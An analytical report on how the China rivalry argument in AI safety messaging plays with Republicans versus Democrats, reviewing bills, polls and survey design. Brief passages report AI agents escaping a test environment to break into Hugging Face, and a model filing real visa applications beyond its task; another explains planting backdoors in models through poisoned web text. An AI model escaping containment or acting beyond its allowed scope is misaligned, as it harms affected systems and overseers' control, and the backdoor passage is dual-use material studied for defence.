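# The China argument in AI safety messaging: how it divides Republicans and Democrats

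## Two opposite uses of the China argument in AI policy

In American debates over artificial intelligence, the China argument is any case for or against an AI policy that rests on rivalry with, or a threat from, China. Some people cite China as a reason for the government to test advanced AI systems or to keep the chips that run them out of Chinese hands, while others cite it as a reason to leave American developers alone. Republicans are, on average, more hostile to China than Democrats are, so advocates of AI safety who use the argument might win over conservatives but also drive progressives away.

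### What safety advocates want, and whose votes they need

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend and cannot stop. Worry about uncontrolled systems grew in Congress after July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes several of the bills under consideration. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a working way to suspend them or shut them down, and would let federal officials step in if a system was causing harm.

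Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already proposed mandatory testing a year earlier. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its developer would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) on request. A developer that refused could not release the system and would owe at least $1 million a day. The testers would estimate, among other things, how likely a system is to slip out of human control. The bill defines this broadly, including both subverting a shutdown mechanism and behaving contrary to instructions, which arguably covers many ordinary malfunctions.

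Advocates also want incident reporting, a duty to tell the government when a system does something harmful or unauthorized. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had a model fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The FRONTIER Act would set national standards for such reports, independent audits, and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

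None of this is law, and neither party can easily make it law alone. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which is why *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) calls bipartisanship a crucial first step. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so from January 2027 their leaders will decide which bills come to a vote. But President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which neither party has. A Republican sponsor does not guarantee passage either. In September the Senate blocked a shutdown bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. An argument that wins Republican votes but loses as many Democratic ones brings a bill no closer to passing.

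### Trump's objection to a slowdown

The China argument for speed is that rules or a slowdown would let China gain the lead. Its most prominent recent use came in September 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed first placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

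Reporters put the idea to Trump the next day at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He answered that the United States was leading China and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports that he conceded the government could add guardrails, though he named none, and that he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces". A day later he called the danger a hoax. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said in a phone call described in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

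Trump gave two reasons, and only one of them involves China. If advanced AI cannot escape control, slowing it down does not protect against that danger, whether or not the country has a rival. The China argument matters to people who think the danger may be real and still do not want to slow down. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, is a clearer example than Trump. He accepted that AI needs some guardrails so that it "doesn't run away", but said the country must not lose its edge over China because losing it would threaten national security.

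The argument had already affected an executive order that year. Trump was due to create a voluntary program in which the government would test powerful new models 90 days before release. He canceled the signing hours beforehand, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Two weeks later, he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

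### The case for restriction

The China argument for restriction supports safety or security measures: protection of AI models against theft, government testing, and above all export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, or access to them, to foreign buyers. Chhabra (2025) argued for these controls when testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He said that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant factor the United States could control that might let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI.

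Legislators of both parties cite the race with China to argue for tighter controls on chips. Mollenkamp, in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this argument for his bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips, and accused the administration of using export controls to bargain in tariff talks. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, used it for a bill that would require certain chips to have a way to verify their location, so that officials could tell if someone had diverted them. Outside Congress, the conservative think tank American Compass makes an "America First" version of the argument in *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, and would prohibit the sale of advanced AI chips to China altogether.

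This is awkward for safety advocates, because chip controls bind China while most of what they ask for would bind American companies. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't mention China, though it lists weaponization by a "foreign adversary" among the incidents that testers should look for. Advocates therefore need an argument that links keeping chips from China to testing American models. Amodei argues that a country with a secure lead can spend some time on safety, and his essay asks for both policies. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that besides slowing the industry, Amodei wants Washington to deny China AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad.

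### How one premise yields both conclusions

In both versions of the argument, China is a dangerous rival, so the United States should stay ahead of it in AI. Trump, Meeks and Amodei agree up to this point.

Advocates of speed add that domestic rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones. They conclude that each rule shrinks the American lead, so the government should not impose it. Advocates of restriction add that Chinese progress depends on things Americans control, chiefly chips, chipmaking tools and the contents of American models. They conclude that the government should withhold the chips and guard the models. If they also argue that a model nobody can control endangers Americans no matter who built it, they have reason to support testing as well.

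The dispute is therefore over whether the United States would lose its lead through restraint at home or through Chinese access to American technology. Hostility to China is compatible with either view. Part of the dispute is about the length of the delays. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are six months ahead. Ninety days of testing would hold a finished model back for half of that lead, and thirty days for a sixth of it. Even these figures overstate the setback, since a company can train its next model while the government tests the last one. And if chip controls delay Chinese developers by more than testing delays American ones, the United States would extend its lead by adopting both measures.

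A real slowdown is harder to defend this way than a month of testing, because its effect on the American lead depends on what China does in the meantime. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risks, thinks that mutual slowing with China "should be easy". Trump wrote that Xi Jinping, China's president, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. The United States could slow down without losing its lead if Coxon is right, but would lose ground for as long as the slowdown lasted if Trump is. The parts of Amodei's plan are also in tension with each other. China's commerce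 ministry took his essay as proof that the United States seeks technological dominance, and one Chinese commentator complained that he wanted China's cooperation while proposing to cut off its chips.

On chips, the disagreement goes down to what winning means. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, would gain a lasting advantage. On that belief, every chip sold to China is a step toward defeat. David Sacks, who shaped much of Trump's AI policy, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and on that definition selling chips to China can count as progress. (The same article has a good deal to say about which companies profit from the race story, which is a separate matter from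 whether the reasoning is sound.)

One government can also draw both conclusions. In November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders meeting in Shenzhen that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that his Commerce Department had just moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Someone who believes that domestic rules and Chinese access to chips would each lose the US its lead should want both policies. The risk for safety advocates is that a Republican can accept the whole case against China, vote for every export control, and still oppose testing American models.

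### The asymmetry hypothesis

The asymmetry hypothesis is that the China argument helps safety advocates with conservatives and hurts them with progressives. Its gain claim is that adding the China argument to the case for a safety measure will make conservatives support the measure more. Its loss claim is that the same addition will make progressives support it less.

Either the gain claim or the loss claim can be true without the other. If only the gain claim holds, mentioning China doesn't change progressives' support, so advocates lose no public support by doing it. If only the loss claim holds, advocates lose progressive support without gaining conservative support. That could happen if conservatives who distrust China already favor the measure. It could also happen if they accept the advocate's premise but draw the president's conclusion from it, in which case the argument might even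 lower conservative support. Both claims could also be true with effects of very different sizes. For most purposes, the argument would be worth using if it raised conservative support by eight points and lowered progressive support by one, but not if it gained one point among conservatives and lost eight among progressives.

The answer may also depend on the policy. The China argument could plausibly gain support for chip controls, which are aimed at China, but not for a kill switch, whose connection to China needs explaining.

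### Why a gap in a poll is not an effect

Much of the available evidence comes from polls, which are well suited to measuring partisan gaps, the differences in percentage points between Republicans and Democrats on the same question. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said AI is developing too fast, a gap of roughly 25 points. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important.

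The poll cannot show that Republicans would become more supportive of AI safety if they were told it helps against China. It measured people's opinions at the time and did not test how they would change after hearing this argument. Republicans who rank competition with China highly may already have taken it into account, and may be unconcerned about the speed of AI for that reason. The poll also does not isolate China as the cause of the gap between the parties, since Republicans and Democrats differ in many other ways, including whether they trust the president who is telling them not to worry.

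Researchers need an experiment to find out whether a message persuades. They randomly assign a sample of Republicans to two groups. One group reads a case for, say, mandatory testing, and the other reads the same case with a passage on China added. Both groups then answer the same question. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average except for the passage, so the difference between their answers estimates its treatment effect, which is the average change in an answer caused by reading it. If support for testing is 52% without the passage and 58% with it, the estimated effect is six points. If support is 52% in both groups, the estimate is zero, however wide the gap between the parties. Testing the claim that the China argument loses support among progressives requires the same experiment with progressives. A sample of Democrats in general is an imperfect substitute because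 averaging could hide a loss on the party's left.

If the comparison group reads nothing, the result mixes the effect of the China passage with the effect of the safety case around it, so it gives an advocate little help in choosing between a draft with the passage and one without it. The study also needs a large sample. With 500 Republicans in each group and opinion split nearly evenly, the 95% margin of error on the effect is about six points either way. If the study includes as many Democrats, the margin on the difference between the two parties' effects is about nine points, so a sample large enough for a good poll could easily miss a modest difference between the parties.

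Dan Cassino, who directs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Mollenkamp that the story of an AI race with China could help activate Republicans and make data centers more palatable to them. But he added that voters were largely not accepting a similar tradeoff over the war in Iran, higher energy prices in return for national security. His view is an informed guess that can't substitute for evidence, and the Iran comparison suggests the race argument could also fail to persuade voters.

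Experiments may overstate how much the China argument for testing AI would sway Republicans in practice, because participants usually read one message and answer within minutes, without hearing a counterargument. Outside a survey, a Republican who hears this argument has likely also heard the president cite China as a reason not to slow down.

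## How far Republicans and Democrats differ on China and on the AI race

Polls show how many people in each party already accept something like the China argument's premise, that China is a dangerous rival, though they can't show whether the argument persuades anyone. The gap between the parties depends a good deal on the question. Republicans and Democrats are 30 points apart on whether China is an enemy, but 13 points apart on whether it wants to dominate the world.

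### Calling China an enemy

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether China is an enemy, a competitor or a partner of the United States. The share choosing "enemy" peaked in 2024, at 59% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats. By January 2026 it had fallen to 44% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats, according to *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026). (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as part of it.) The gap between the parties hardly changed, going from 31 points to 30.

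Almost all of the Republican drop came between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025, by which time Trump was back in office. The Democratic drop was smaller that year and larger the next, so the gap shrank to 23 points and then widened again. A single poll is therefore an unreliable guide. Between January and March 2022, the "enemy" share fell by ten points in each party, possibly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine made China look better by comparison.

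The share of people who call China an enemy fell by the same number of points in both parties, but the proportional drop was much larger among Democrats. In under two years, the Democratic share halved while the Republican share fell by a quarter. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to call China an enemy in 2024, and about three times as likely by 2026.

Age divides Republicans on China almost as much as party divides the country. Among Republicans, 55% of those aged 50 and over call China an enemy, against 32% of those under 50, most of whom (57%) call it a competitor. The figures for Democrats who call China an enemy are 18% and 10%. The parties are 37 points apart among older Americans and 22 among younger ones. The Reagan Institute, which is linked to Ronald Reagan's presidential foundation, asked 1,555 people about 11 possible concerns about China in the summer of 2026.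 *New US political divide emerges* (Yang, 2026) reports that worry rose steeply with age on almost all of them. One survey can't show whether today's young adults will become more hostile as they get older. If they don't, messages that rely on hostility to China will lose part of their Republican audience over time.

Most Republicans and most Democrats do not have a favorable opinion of China. In Pew's March 2026 survey, 18% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats did, up from 10% and 18% in 2023. The gap between the parties widened from 8 points to 16, mostly in the last year, when the favorable share rose 8 points among Democrats and 2 points among Republicans.

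The "enemy" figures also understate Democrats' concern about China, because 72% of them call it a competitor. Between 83% and 96% of younger and older members of each party call China either an enemy or a competitor, according to Pew. An advocate who describes China as a competitor is therefore using a word that nearly everyone accepts, while only one Democrat in seven would choose "enemy".

### Why the Chicago Council found a record gap

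The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank that has polled Americans on foreign policy since 1974, describes a sharper divide. *The Growing Partisan Divide on US Foreign Policy*, a study by Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues that the Council released in January 2026, argues that Republicans and Democrats once viewed engagement with China similarly but no longer do. The Star's article on the study, *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens*, reports a 16-point gap in the parties' feelings toward China, the widest in half a century.

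The Council's record gap of 16 points and Pew's stable gap of about 30 measure different things. The Council asks people to rate a country on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), then compares the parties' averages. Democrats averaged 42 in October 2025, so a 16-point gap would put Republicans at about 26. Pew compares the share of each party that chooses the most hostile of three labels.

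A modest difference in averages can produce a large difference in the share of people beyond some cutoff. Suppose that ratings in each party follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and that everyone who rates China below 25 calls it an enemy. With averages of 42 for Democrats and 26 for Republicans, about 20% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans would call China an enemy. The 16-degree gap on the thermometer would produce a 28-point gap in answers to Pew's question, close to what Pew finds.

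The trends are compatible too. The Council's record covers five decades, and for most of that time the parties felt much the same about China. The Pew figures above begin in 2021, after the parties had split. The thermometer also registers changes that the "enemy" question misses. A Democrat whose rating rises from 35 to 50 raises the party's average, but probably called China a competitor both before and after. Pew's favorability question picks up some of this movement, which may be why its gap widened as well. Still, the gap is a record on the thermometer but not on every measure of opinion. In 2015, Pew's telephone polls found Democrats 17 points more favorable to China than Republicans.

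The gap may have stopped growing. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that Democrats gave China an average of 45 degrees and Republicans 31 in the Council's July 2026 survey, a gap of 14 degrees. The change from 16 is too small to mean much, since the October poll interviewed only about 1,000 adults of all parties. The warming since 2024 is much larger, with Democrats up 16 degrees and Republicans up 11. Pew ran its own thermometer in September 2026, and *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy, 2026) likewise describes feelings that are warmer than in 2021, cold overall, and sharply divided by party and generation.

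The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that 66% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans want the United States to pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China rather than actively work to limit its power. The Democratic figure was 47% a year earlier, and the gap between the parties was the widest since the question was first asked in 2006. To explain the Democratic shift, the Council suggests that Democrats who accepted competition with China under Biden may not trust Trump to conduct it, that Democrats worry more about corruption and threats to democracy at home, and that they dislike the tariffs. Dina Smeltz, who directs the polling, attributes much of the shift to the tariffs.

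Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. But Democrats moved 19 points in the year the presidency changed hands, and China did not change that much, so some of them were presumably reacting to Trump's China policy. That part of the gap could shrink under a Democratic president, as could the effect of any message that Democrats associate with Trump.

### Divisions within each party

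Republicans differ widely among themselves on China. In July 2026, 63% of Republicans who identify with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred cooperation. MAGA supporters were 61% of the Republicans surveyed. Weighting the two groups by size gives an estimate of about 55% of all Republicans in favor of limiting China's power, down from 63% the year before. In the Council's 2025 figures, 73% of MAGA Republicans, 55% of other Republicans and 44% of Democrats saw China's rise as a critical threat, so non-MAGA Republicans were closer to Democrats than to MAGA Republicans.

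Democrats differ less by ideology than Republicans do. In July 2026, 72% of liberal Democrats and 64% of moderate and conservative ones favored cooperation. Pew Research Center's *Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans* (2025) reports the same pattern in an earlier survey, which asked people to name the country that poses the greatest threat to the United States. Among Democrats, 31% of moderates and conservatives named China, as did 25% of liberals. Among Republicans, 68% of conservatives and 45% of moderates and liberals named it, a 23-point difference.

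These differences within each party matter for the asymmetry hypothesis, which holds that the China argument gains support among conservatives and loses it among progressives. The most hawkish Republicans are older, more conservative and more attached to Trump than the party as a whole. Liberal Democrats are only slightly less hawkish on China than other Democrats, so if the argument repels progressives in particular, the reason is probably less their opinion of China than what they think the argument is meant to justify, such as a larger military budget or favors to technology companies. However, "liberal" is a much broader category than the activist left, which none of these polls measures separately.

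### Cutting trade and restricting technology

Republicans and Democrats disagree most about measures that would raise prices. In spring 2026, 59% of Republicans but only 21% of Democrats favored a significant reduction in trade with China, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026). The gap was wider on higher tariffs, which 74% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats favored. But majorities of both parties, 87% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats, supported prohibiting American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China.

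The wording of the questions explains some of the contrast. The Council asks about cutting trade "even if" it means higher costs for consumers, and 92% of Democrats believed that tariffs on Chinese goods had raised the cost of living. The technology question mentions no cost to consumers, and the companies that would lose sales would probably get less sympathy than shoppers facing higher prices. Opinion on trade is also less fixed than the 38-point gap suggests. Seven in ten Republicans, and slightly more Democrats, favored lowering tariffs on Chinese goods if China bought more American farm products. At least some Republicans evidently support both reducing trade with China and a deal that would increase it.

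The parties agree on the technology restrictions only in the sense that a majority of each supports them. The 26-point gap between them is new. In 2024, 78% of Democrats and roughly 83% of Republicans supported the restrictions. Democratic support then fell to 56% in 2025 before recovering slightly, while Republican support held steady. Democratic support fell even though the China argument fits chip controls more naturally than any other measure. Whatever the cause, advocates of export controls can no longer assume that Democrats are as committed to them as Republicans are.

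Public support also does not settle the policy. Most Republicans oppose selling sensitive technology to China in general, but by May 2026 the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its advanced H200 chips to customers there. Restrictions on the Chinese side had so far prevented the sales. A voter can oppose selling sensitive technology to China without knowing what an H200 is, or without minding much when a president they trust makes an exception.

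### Wanting the United States to lead in AI

In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it extremely or very important. Another 32% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats called it somewhat important, while 14% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said it mattered little or not at all.

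The 20-point partisan gap is smaller than the 30-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults. Only 26% of adults under 30 consider American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. Men are 14 points more likely than women to hold that view. A message about winning the AI race should therefore appeal most to older people, men and Republicans.

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to believe that China is ahead in AI, but less likely to think it matters. In the same survey, 43% of Democrats think China is more advanced and 9% think the United States is, compared with 30% and 17% of Republicans. About a third of each party is not sure. These results rule out, at least in its simple form, the explanation that the partisan gap exists because Republicans are more worried that China is ahead. Trump has said that the United States is leading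 China and gave this as a reason not to slow down, but only about a sixth of Republicans agree that it is leading.

Pew's question on leadership does not mention China, so a wish to lead could reflect enthusiasm for AI as much as fear of a rival. To separate the two, RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. It asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how important American leadership in AI is, and how concerned they would be if China became the leader. The answers were nearly identical, with 37% giving the maximum rating to the first question and 38% to the second. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, with sex, education and age held constant, people more familiar with AI applications care more about American leadership but are no more worried about Chinese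 leadership. RAND infers that many people want American leadership in order to take advantage of the technology, and that worry about China leading comes from a broader view of China as a competitor.

This is plausible, though the evidence is thin. People estimated their own familiarity with AI, and those who follow it closely may have absorbed more talk of a race from the companies and the government. The published analysis also doesn't control for party. It offers a reason Americans in general might want to lead, but doesn't explain why Republicans want to more than Democrats do.

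The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 helps with that. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to give high priority to promoting technological innovation. They diverged more on competition with other countries, which Republicans were likelier to rank highly. If Republicans wanted to lead mainly because they are keener on the technology, one would expect them to stand apart on innovation too. Since they don't, rivalry with other countries is the better explanation of the partisan difference, even if opportunity explains much of the wish to lead among Americans as a whole. (Innovation is admittedly an easy thing to endorse, which would tend to hide a difference in enthusiasm.)

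In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. This suggests that Republicans who care about competing with China are not, as a group, indifferent to the danger that safety advocates talk about. But respondents could call every goal important, so the poll doesn't show which goal they would put first if two conflicted.

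The parties differ more over cooperating with foreign governments than over protecting the public at home. In May 2026 Fox News (2026) found that Democrats were only six points more likely than Republicans to prioritize protecting the public interest in AI policy. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. A plan like Amodei's, which depends on agreements among governments, faces this partisan difference even if China isn't mentioned.

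A further complication for the gain claim is that MAGA Republicans, the most hawkish large group on China, are less likely than other Republicans to think the government regulates AI too little. The shares are 40% and 54%, according to El Baz and Bach (2026) in *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*. The Republicans who most readily accept the premise of the China argument would therefore have to change their views the most to support regulation.

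### Seeing a threat and giving it priority

People who agree that China threatens the United States can still disagree about how much attention the threat deserves. The polls can be used to separate these two questions roughly. The table shows the percentage of each party that chose a given answer, moving from questions about what China is or wants to questions about how much it matters.

| Answer | Source and date | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
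|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's growing economic or military power is a threat | Chicago Council, spring 2026 | 88 | 87 | 1 |
| China wants to play a dominant role in the world | Chicago Council, spring 2026 | 89 | 76 | 13 |
| China's rise is a critical threat | Chicago Council, July 2025 | 66 | 44 | 22 |
| Limiting China's influence is a very important goal | Chicago Council, July 2025 | 58 | 31 | 27 |
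| China is the greatest threat of any country | Pew, spring 2025 | 58 | 28 | 30 |

The first row combines two answers. The Council asked which was the greater threat, China's economic power or its military power, and also accepted the answer that China is not a threat. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose military power (36% to 24%) and less likely to choose economic power (52% to 63%), but the totals differ by only one point. People who are barely worried may still pick a threat when offered two, so the true gap is probably wider, but it would have to be much wider to approach the gaps in the rows below.

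On these figures, at most about half of the partisan gap concerns whether China is a threat at all, and probably much less. The rest concerns how serious the threat is and what it should take priority over. The estimate is loose because the questions differ in wording and date, and because "critical threat" combines whether China is a threat with how serious the threat is. But other results support it. In Pew's 2025 survey, Democrats named Russia as the greatest threat more often than China (39% to 28%), and a person who ranks Russia first may still be quite worried about China. Among people who named China, 65% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats said it poses a great deal of threat to national security, and the parties rated the economic threat about equally. Democrats who rank China first thus describe the threat in similar terms to Republicans who do, but fewer Democrats rank it first.

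Limiting Chinese influence came last among the 11 foreign policy goals that the Council offered Democrats, and the threats that concerned them most were domestic. The Council found a record partisan gap, but the Reagan Institute found less of a partisan split over China than over any other specific foreign policy issue. The difference is easier to understand given that the institute asked about concerns on which the parties readily agree, such as fentanyl and human rights abuses. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* describes a similar mix of agreement and disagreement in an autumn 2026 survey commissioned by the Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council. Both parties view the Chinese government negatively and the Chinese people favorably, but Republicans want the United States to stay stronger than China, whereas Democrats are divided over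 whether they could live with China as an equal.

Democrats give competing with China a low priority, but technology is a partial exception. In 2025, 57% of them told the Chicago Council that maintaining the American technological edge was a very important goal in relations with China, only 11 points fewer than Republicans. When Pew asked about leading in AI a year later, 34% of Democrats called it extremely or very important, 20 points fewer than Republicans. The questions aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that part of the Democratic reluctance is about AI rather than China. Democrats who think AI is moving too fast have a reason to care less about winning an AI race, whoever the opponent is.

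## The case for using China to reach conservatives

Some advocates of AI safety, several of them conservatives, think China is the best subject to raise with Republicans. They argue that conservatives distrust regulation but accept that the government must defend the country. A senator who would reject mandatory testing of AI models as red tape might therefore vote for the same tests as a defense measure.

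### Testing as defense rather than regulation

Part of the difficulty is the word "safety". AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* describes policymakers and investors who hear it and immediately think of compliance costs, slowdowns and lost market share. (AE Studio is a company that works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.)

Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he attacks the "safetyism" of earlier approaches, which he says would have overregulated AI. Yet, like AI safety advocates, he wants federal agencies to test the most advanced systems independently, and he calls releases of the latest models "national security events." In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*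 (2026), he argues that only the federal government can fully assess what AI systems could do to national security. He asks Congress to write the government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into law, while also calling for deregulation. On this view, testing informs the government, much like gathering intelligence, so a conservative can support it without supporting regulation.

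Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, makes a more emotional appeal in his Townhall article *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* (2025). He writes that Reagan battled Soviet communism and conservatives must now fight threats "from the Chinese Communist Party to rogue regimes and terrorist groups". But he spends more of the article on Google, Meta and OpenAI, which he accuses of censorship and colluding with the Biden administration. If the article persuades conservatives to support safeguards, they may be acting as much out of dislike of Silicon Valley as fear of China.

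The most direct testimony that the approach works comes from AE Studio, which pitched alignment to Republican lawmakers and their staff before the 2024 election. *Making a conservative case for alignment* reports that technological supremacy and national security "consistently resonated" with them, and that examples of weak security at AI companies, together with worries about Chinese theft, made the problem seem urgent. But AE Studio was assessing its own pitch, and it had no comparison group that heard the pitch without China. It also asked for something fairly easy to grant. The lawmakers were receptive to a large public research effort, and AE Studio told its readers that a conservative approach to alignment does not require slowing progress.

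### How Chinese theft leads to testing American models

Most Republican legislators who use the China argument for restriction propose chip controls but not testing of American models. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who called the AI race "a moral fight" (Fortune, 2026), sponsored a bill that would require chip companies to certify that American customers had a chance to buy their chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says in a press release (FDD Action, 2026) that America can't win "if we equip our adversary with our most valuable technology".

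John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, focuses on Chinese AI systems in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025). He worries about both what China could build and whom it would share its AI with.

Theft and sabotage provide a better link to safety measures at home. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told Moolenaar's committee that Chinese companies open fraudulent accounts with American developers, query their models on a huge scale and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Chinese hackers could do more damage by stealing a model's weights, since they could then run an exact copy and strip out its safeguards. Anyone who takes this seriously has a reason to support rules requiring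 American companies to protect their models.

Mahmood also warned of sabotage. Developers train models on text from the public internet, so a hostile government could plant text there that gives a model a backdoor, which makes it misbehave when it encounters a hidden trigger but seem safe otherwise. Researchers have put backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters with as few as 250 documents. To find a backdoor planted by China, testers would need to detect hidden misbehavior in American models, and safety advocates want the same skill for finding misbehavior that nobody planted. This is probably the strongest version of the China argument for testing, because it gives a legislator who cares only about China a reason to have American models inspected.

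Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, linked China to AI safety differently when he testified to the committee in June 2025. He said the United States is in two AI races with China (Beall, 2025). The first is for commercial and military advantage, which he wants the United States to win through deregulation and faster adoption. The second is toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he said "cannot be won – only survived". He would therefore be open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify that the other was complying.

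Beall's distinction lets a hawkish legislator support an agreement with China while remaining tough on China. But the legislator first has to believe that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it. China's hostility isn't evidence of that, so an advocate would still have to make the ordinary safety case. AE Studio faces the same problem when it argues that an AI system beyond human control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese system would.

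### Partisan gaps in the AI Policy Institute's survey

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the most detailed polling on these measures by party. The institute, a nonprofit that argues for caution on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It recruited them from opt-in online panels and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote.

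The full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that respondents to the questions about security measures read one argument for the measure and one against it, then said whether they supported it. The institute describes most of its other policy questions as forced choices between two approaches. For the off switch, respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement, with no opposing argument. The table gives the percentage of each party in favor, from the largest Republican lead to the largest Democratic one.

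| Measure or choice | Format | Republicans | Democrats | Republican lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI for China, Russia and other adversaries | Support or oppose | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| Government testing for national security risks | Support or oppose | 65 | 56 | 9 |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | Support or oppose | 71 | 65 | 6 |
| Formal safety review before release | Support or oppose | 66 | 64 | 2 |
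| Mandatory safety tests before release | Support or oppose | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Keeping AI from America's enemies, over freedom to innovate | Forced choice | 74 | 77 | −3 |
| Guaranteed off switch | Agree or disagree | 83 | 88 | −5 |
| Mandatory safety and security standards, over no regulation | Forced choice | 77 | 82 | −5 |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Support or oppose | 49 | 55 | −6 |
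| Safety review, over a focus on AI opportunity | Forced choice | 62 | 74 | −12 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, over no regulation | Forced choice | 56 | 73 | −17 |

Republicans lead on the three security measures at the top, as the case for the China argument would predict, but some of those leads could be sampling error. If each party group has 340 people and about 65% of each supports a measure, the standard error of one party's figure is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 340), or 2.6 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the parties is √2 times as large, about 3.7 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points (1.96 × 3.7).

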